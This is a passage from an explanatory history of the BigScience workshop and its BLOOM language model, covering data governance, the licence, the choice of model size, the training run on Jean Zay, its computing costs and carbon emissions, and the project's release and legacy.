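The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so BigScience had to overlap stages of work that it would ideally have done in order. These were agreeing on rules for handling other people's text, looking for sources that met them, cleaning the text, and analysing the result before training. While volunteers were filling in the catalogue, other groups were still planning how to host and process the text. The main training run began less than three months after the December count.

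The data governance group had designed an international organisation in which the owners of text would keep control over its use through agreements with the institutions hosting it. According to Le Scao and colleagues, BigScience did not have enough time to establish this organisation fully before training, so it applied only parts of the idea. It asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that it could treat each one differently. It was eventually able to offer direct access to 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS.

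Because the groups worked in parallel, they also sometimes used each other's unfinished work. For example, BigScience first trained its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, on part of ROOTS that still contained duplicates, and found entire web addresses in the tokeniser's vocabulary. This mistake was easy to correct, unlike a problem discovered after months of training.

### The December event and the licence

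The third public event took place online on 8 December 2021, during NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It consisted of round tables of about half an hour each, on subjects including T0, multilingual models, training instabilities and carbon emissions (BigScience, 2021).

One of the round tables covered the ethical and legal questions of sharing a large dataset and the model trained on it. Its hosts included Yacine Jernite and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who both worked on BLOOM's licence. This is the earliest dated evidence of discussions relevant to the licence, but it does not prove that drafting had begun. Hugging Face states only that BigScience developed the licence during the project. Work on it probably started in late 2021 or early 2022.

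The participants first considered banning commercial use. But Jernite and colleagues recall that commercial use was hard to define, and that whether a use was commercial was often less relevant to the risk of harm than its other features. For example, a hospital and a scammer might both use the model to make money. BigScience therefore wrote a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use the model but prohibits particular harmful applications. The group took ideas from the European Union's planned AI Act and from the misuses listed in BLOOM's documentation.

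BigScience probably held a fourth event early in 2022, because it numbered the December event Episode 3 and the closing workshop in May Episode 5. Its events were usually two to three months apart, which would put Episode 4 in February or March, but the exact date is uncertain.

### Why BLOOM has 176 billion parameters

In the summer of 2021, the founders wrote of a model with "up to 210 billion" parameters. Its final size depended on the available computing time and how much text it should be trained on.

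BigScience had 18 weeks on a section of Jean Zay with 416 new GPUs. It kept 32 in reserve, and the remaining 384 gave it about 1.16 million GPU hours. Le Scao and colleagues estimated how much computation this would allow, subtracted a margin for breakdowns, and arrived at a budget of about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly 23 per cent more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

A standard approximation relates this budget to the size of the model:

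C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a fixed C, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. The scaling research that the group relied on favoured a large model, with 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion training tokens. But so little text would have included hardly any in the rarer languages. The group therefore decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens, which limited the model to roughly 160 to 200 billion parameters.

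Within that range, the group chose a shape for its speed. It measured 20 possible shapes and shortlisted three, two with 178 billion parameters and one with 176 billion. It rejected one of the larger two because part of its design was far from anything in the literature. The 176-billion model ran about 3 per cent faster than the remaining 178-billion model and, because it had fewer layers, would also respond more quickly in use.

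The earlier figure of 210 billion parameters was an upper limit, and the formula gives about 216 billion for 300 billion tokens. The final size therefore looks more like a refinement of the plan than a cut.

In March 2022, the month the main run began, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that models of this kind were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. By their calculations, BigScience should have used its computing budget to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. BigScience could hardly have done this even if the result had come earlier, because ROOTS did not contain nearly enough text.

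## The final training run and the end of the workshop, March to July 2022

### Training BLOOM

BigScience started the main run on 11 March 2022, at 8:42 p.m. Paris time. The run used 384 Nvidia A100 processors, which were part of an extension to Jean Zay. According to CNRS, the extension went into service at the start of that year. The project expected training to take three to four months, and it took 117 days.

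One copy of BLOOM filled 48 processors. The engineers spread the model's layers across them and also split individual layers between several processors. There was room for eight copies, which processed different parts of the text at the same time. After every step, the software combined the adjustments from all eight to keep the copies identical. In the fastest set-up, each processor performed 156 trillion operations per second, half its theoretical maximum. According to InfoQ (2022), Nvidia considered about 150 trillion the highest speed achievable with these processors.

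After the trouble with the 104-billion-parameter trial, the main run was fairly uneventful. The loss jumped only once, and the model soon recovered. One or two processors failed each week, but the system automatically switched to spares from a reserve of 32 and saved a copy of the model every three hours, so each failure caused little delay. A bug in the program that loaded the text and a shortage of disk space caused stoppages of five to ten hours. Le Scao and colleagues write that BLOOM needed less human intervention than comparable projects such as OPT, a model of almost the same size that Meta released in 2022.

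Anyone could follow the run. BigScience posted updates on Twitter and put the training curves and intermediate checkpoints on Hugging Face's website, and its engineers published a log of the problems they met. This openness addressed one of the founders' complaints about GPT-3, that outsiders could not see how the model had changed during training.

Many people watched the training, but far fewer carried it out, and Hugging Face credits "a small group of dedicated people" in its account of the engineering. The company assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training and paid for all the infrastructure apart from the supercomputer. Developers at Microsoft and Nvidia, whose software BigScience had adapted, gave advice and wrote code. IDRIS staff maintained the supercomputer, and volunteers from the engineering group also helped.

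The team had planned to train the model on each of the roughly 341 billion tokens in ROOTS once. During training, after DeepMind published evidence that models of this kind needed more text, the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion. This increased the total by only 7 per cent and gave BLOOM about two tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's calculations for the same computing budget implied about twenty.

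### How many hours the training took

The length of the run and the number of processors give a simple check on the reported computing time:

384 processors × 24 hours × 117 days = 1,078,272 GPU hours

The official figure is 1,082,990, less than half a per cent higher. It corresponds to 117.5 days, slightly longer than the time from the start on 11 March to 6 July, the end date that Hugging Face gives. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports a training time of 118 days, 5 hours and 41 minutes, which would put the end on 8 July. That figure may include some test runs before the official start. The run used about 93 per cent of the 1.16 million hours that BigScience had planned for.

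CNRS said in its press release that the training was "equal to 5 million hours of computer processing", and GENCI published the same number. This is nearly five times the true figure, but it matches the amount the founders had requested in February 2021. Whoever wrote the statement probably mistook the size of the grant for the length of the training. CNRS also said in the same passage that BLOOM had evaluated trillions of words, but the model was trained on 366 billion tokens.

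Across the whole workshop, BigScience's experiments on Jean Zay used 3.46 million GPU hours, not five million, according to Luccioni and colleagues. The final run used a little under a third of that total. About 2.2 million of the hours were on V100s, an older type of processor, and 1.24 million were on A100s.

The total is hard to compare with the request because it combines hours on two types of GPU. Jean Zay's GPUs were all V100s when the founders applied, according to Tunstall, and an A100 does considerably more work in an hour. If GENCI had counted each A100 hour as about 2.3 V100 hours, the project would have used almost exactly five million V100 hours. That is a guess, and BigScience may instead have left part of its grant unused.

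### What the computing time was worth

Since the computing time was free, any price is an estimate. Hugging Face valued the grant at €3 million. Nature's *Open-Source Language AI Challenges Big Tech's Models* (2022) valued the publicly funded computing time used to train BLOOM at US$7 million. A euro was worth only slightly more than a dollar that summer, so the exchange rate explains very little of the gap.

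Neither source explains how it calculated its figure. Hugging Face applied its figure to the grant and Nature applied its figure to the training, but Nature's also makes more sense for the grant. Over the grant's five million GPU hours, Nature's $7 million comes to $1.40 per hour. Over the final run alone, it would be about $6.50, which seems too much for one processor. Hugging Face's €3 million comes to €0.60 per hour for the grant or €2.80 for the final run, and either is possible.

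A third estimate, in BigScience's documentation for the model, is the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments and the smaller versions of BLOOM. It is less precise than the other two but clearer about what it covers, and is probably the safest to use. None of the three includes wages, such as those of the Hugging Face engineers, or the value of the volunteers' unpaid work.

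### Energy and emissions

The founders had complained that nobody properly documented the carbon emissions of language models. BigScience did document its own, although the published totals differ.

The final run is usually said to have used 433 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. Luccioni and colleagues estimated this by multiplying the GPU hours by 400 watts, the rated power of an A100, because they could not track consumption throughout the run. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and they assumed emissions of 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. This gives 24.7 tonnes, which GENCI later publicised as "25 tonnes".

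That figure excludes 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the equipment and 14.6 tonnes for the power that the machine needed just to be switched on and cooled. Luccioni and colleagues add these to reach a total of 50.5 tonnes, but their own measurements suggest that this is slightly too high. The A100 section of Jean Zay drew about 200 kilowatts in total during training, or some 564 MWh over the run, while their two electricity figures add up to 690 MWh.

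Le Scao and colleagues give 81 tonnes for the same run. Almost all of the difference comes from idle consumption, which they put at 45 tonnes and Luccioni and colleagues put at 14.6. Luccioni and colleagues describe how they measured idle consumption, so their lower total is better supported.

They also compared BLOOM with three other large models, counting only the electricity used for training:

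| Model | Parameters | Energy | Emissions per kWh | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh | 429 g | 502 tonnes |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 1,066 MWh | 330 g | 352 tonnes |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | 324 MWh | 231 g | 70 tonnes |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 MWh | 57 g | 25 tonnes |

BLOOM used a third more energy than OPT but caused much lower emissions. With OPT's electricity supply, it would have emitted about 100 tonnes, so most of BigScience's advantage came from training in France. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM at 220 tonnes, far above the published figures, because its general method used different assumptions about location and electricity.

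The final run accounted for only 37 per cent of the energy that BigScience used on Jean Zay. The abandoned 104-billion-parameter trial used another 23 per cent, and a series of models with about a billion parameters used 14 per cent. Generating the electricity for all the experiments emitted about 66 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Luccioni and colleagues estimated the workshop's total emissions at 124 tonnes after including equipment manufacturing and idle power, but they seem to have added these to the wrong subtotal. Their component figures add up to about 140 tonnes.

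### From the closing workshop to the release

BigScience held its closing event on 27 May 2022 in Dublin, at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). People could also attend online. Akiki and colleagues count it as the last of six project-wide events.

The published proceedings, *Challenges & Perspectives in Creating Large Language Models* (2022), contain twelve papers. Several came from BigScience groups, including one on using T0 with historical texts and another on the difficulty of testing for bias in many languages. Others came from outside, such as EleutherAI's paper on its 20-billion-parameter model. After the poster session, the organisers gave an hour to BigScience as a whole and twenty minutes each to data governance, data, modelling, prompts and evaluation.

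BLOOM was then on day 77 of its 117 days of training. The project released an early version on 17 June, according to Nature. Training ended on 6 July, and Hugging Face announced the release of the finished model on 12 July.

The release included the intermediate checkpoints and the optimiser states, which researchers need to continue training from a given point. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the model, but running it took about eight A100 GPUs. For people without that hardware, Hugging Face offered a version they could use over the internet, which at first ran on Google's chips.

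Luccioni and colleagues later monitored an online version of BLOOM for about 18 days, during which it received 558 requests an hour. About three quarters of the energy went into keeping the model loaded in memory. At the measured rate of 19 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a day, the service would have taken about three and a half years to emit the 24.7 tonnes that training did.

### Why accounts give different end dates

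Akiki and colleagues suggest 27 May as the initiative's end date, if it must have one. The date follows from the founders' choice of a one-year workshop, which ends with its last session, even though the project's main product was still unfinished. The "more organized efforts" stopped in May, although several groups were still finishing their work or discussing new ideas. BigScience's documentation for BLOOM also dates the project from May 2021 to May 2022.

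The best end date is May 2022 for the workshop and 12 July for the model. People who think of BigScience mainly as the project that built BLOOM naturally date its end to July. Akiki and colleagues themselves describe BigScience as lasting a year and a half, which fits the period from the first planning in January 2021 to the model's release. GENCI says the groups worked until "mid-2022", which would cover either date.

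### What BigScience produced after the release

By late 2022, the project had led to at least 16 papers besides those on ROOTS and BLOOM, according to Akiki and colleagues. The groups on biomedical and historical texts had become separate projects. Akiki and colleagues also list two new initiatives. BigCode works on models for computer code, and BigLAM works with libraries, archives and museums. The European Commission funded another consortium on models that combine speech and text. In November 2022, the trade publication HPCwire gave GENCI, IDRIS and Hugging Face its award for the year's best collaboration in supercomputing.

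In July 2022 Hugging Face called BLOOM "the seed of a living family of models" and said work had started on a version that could follow instructions. The workshop also planned to add languages, compress the model without making it worse, and use it as the basis for more complex designs.

BigScience delivered the first of these with BLOOMZ, which it made by training BLOOM further with the same method as T0. It had mostly stopped adding to the family of models by June 2024, when the journal version of the BLOOM paper came out. That paper also describes five smaller models, from 559 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and a few versions adapted for searching and comparing texts. BigScience trained the smaller models separately rather than compressing BLOOM, and the paper still lists the original 46 human languages.

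One likely reason is that people moved on to other models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* cites research on Hugging Face's website which found that developers typically work intensely with a model when it comes out and soon switch to newer ones. BLOOM also had no permanent organisation behind it.

### Whether other projects adopted the approach

The founders had wanted people to judge BigScience by its long-term influence on how researchers organise large projects. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker and three colleagues, one of them at Hugging Face, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, including BigScience. They write that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" approach, in which a small team builds the model and outsiders join only after its release. They name BigScience, EleutherAI and the newer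 project Marin as exceptions.

EleutherAI was already working this way before BigScience began, so only Marin could have taken the approach from BigScience. Marin publishes its research process from the first day and accepts contributions through the same tools as open-source software projects. The study presents Marin as building on the earlier projects, but this doesn't show that BigScience in particular inspired it. The interviews covered mature projects, most with widely downloaded models, and could have missed smaller collaborations. Even so, three exceptions are few for an approach that BigScience hoped would spread.

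The use of public supercomputers shows clearer signs of continuity. *CroissantLLM* (2024) describes a French and English model trained on Jean Zay with a public grant, using 99,648 GPU hours and a modified version of BLOOM's training software. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model on the Jean Zay Supercomputer* (2026), training the open model Lucie took 574,564 GPU hours on a newer section of the machine, about 5 per cent of that section's annual capacity.

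BigScience had shown that Jean Zay could handle a very large training run, which may have made later projects of this kind easier to propose. But GENCI was already giving computing time to open AI research before BigScience applied, and projects did not need to recruit hundreds of volunteers to get a public grant. These later models clearly share the public computer and the open release with BigScience, but the evidence that others adopted its way of organising people is much weaker.

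In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and promised to keep its platform open (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*).
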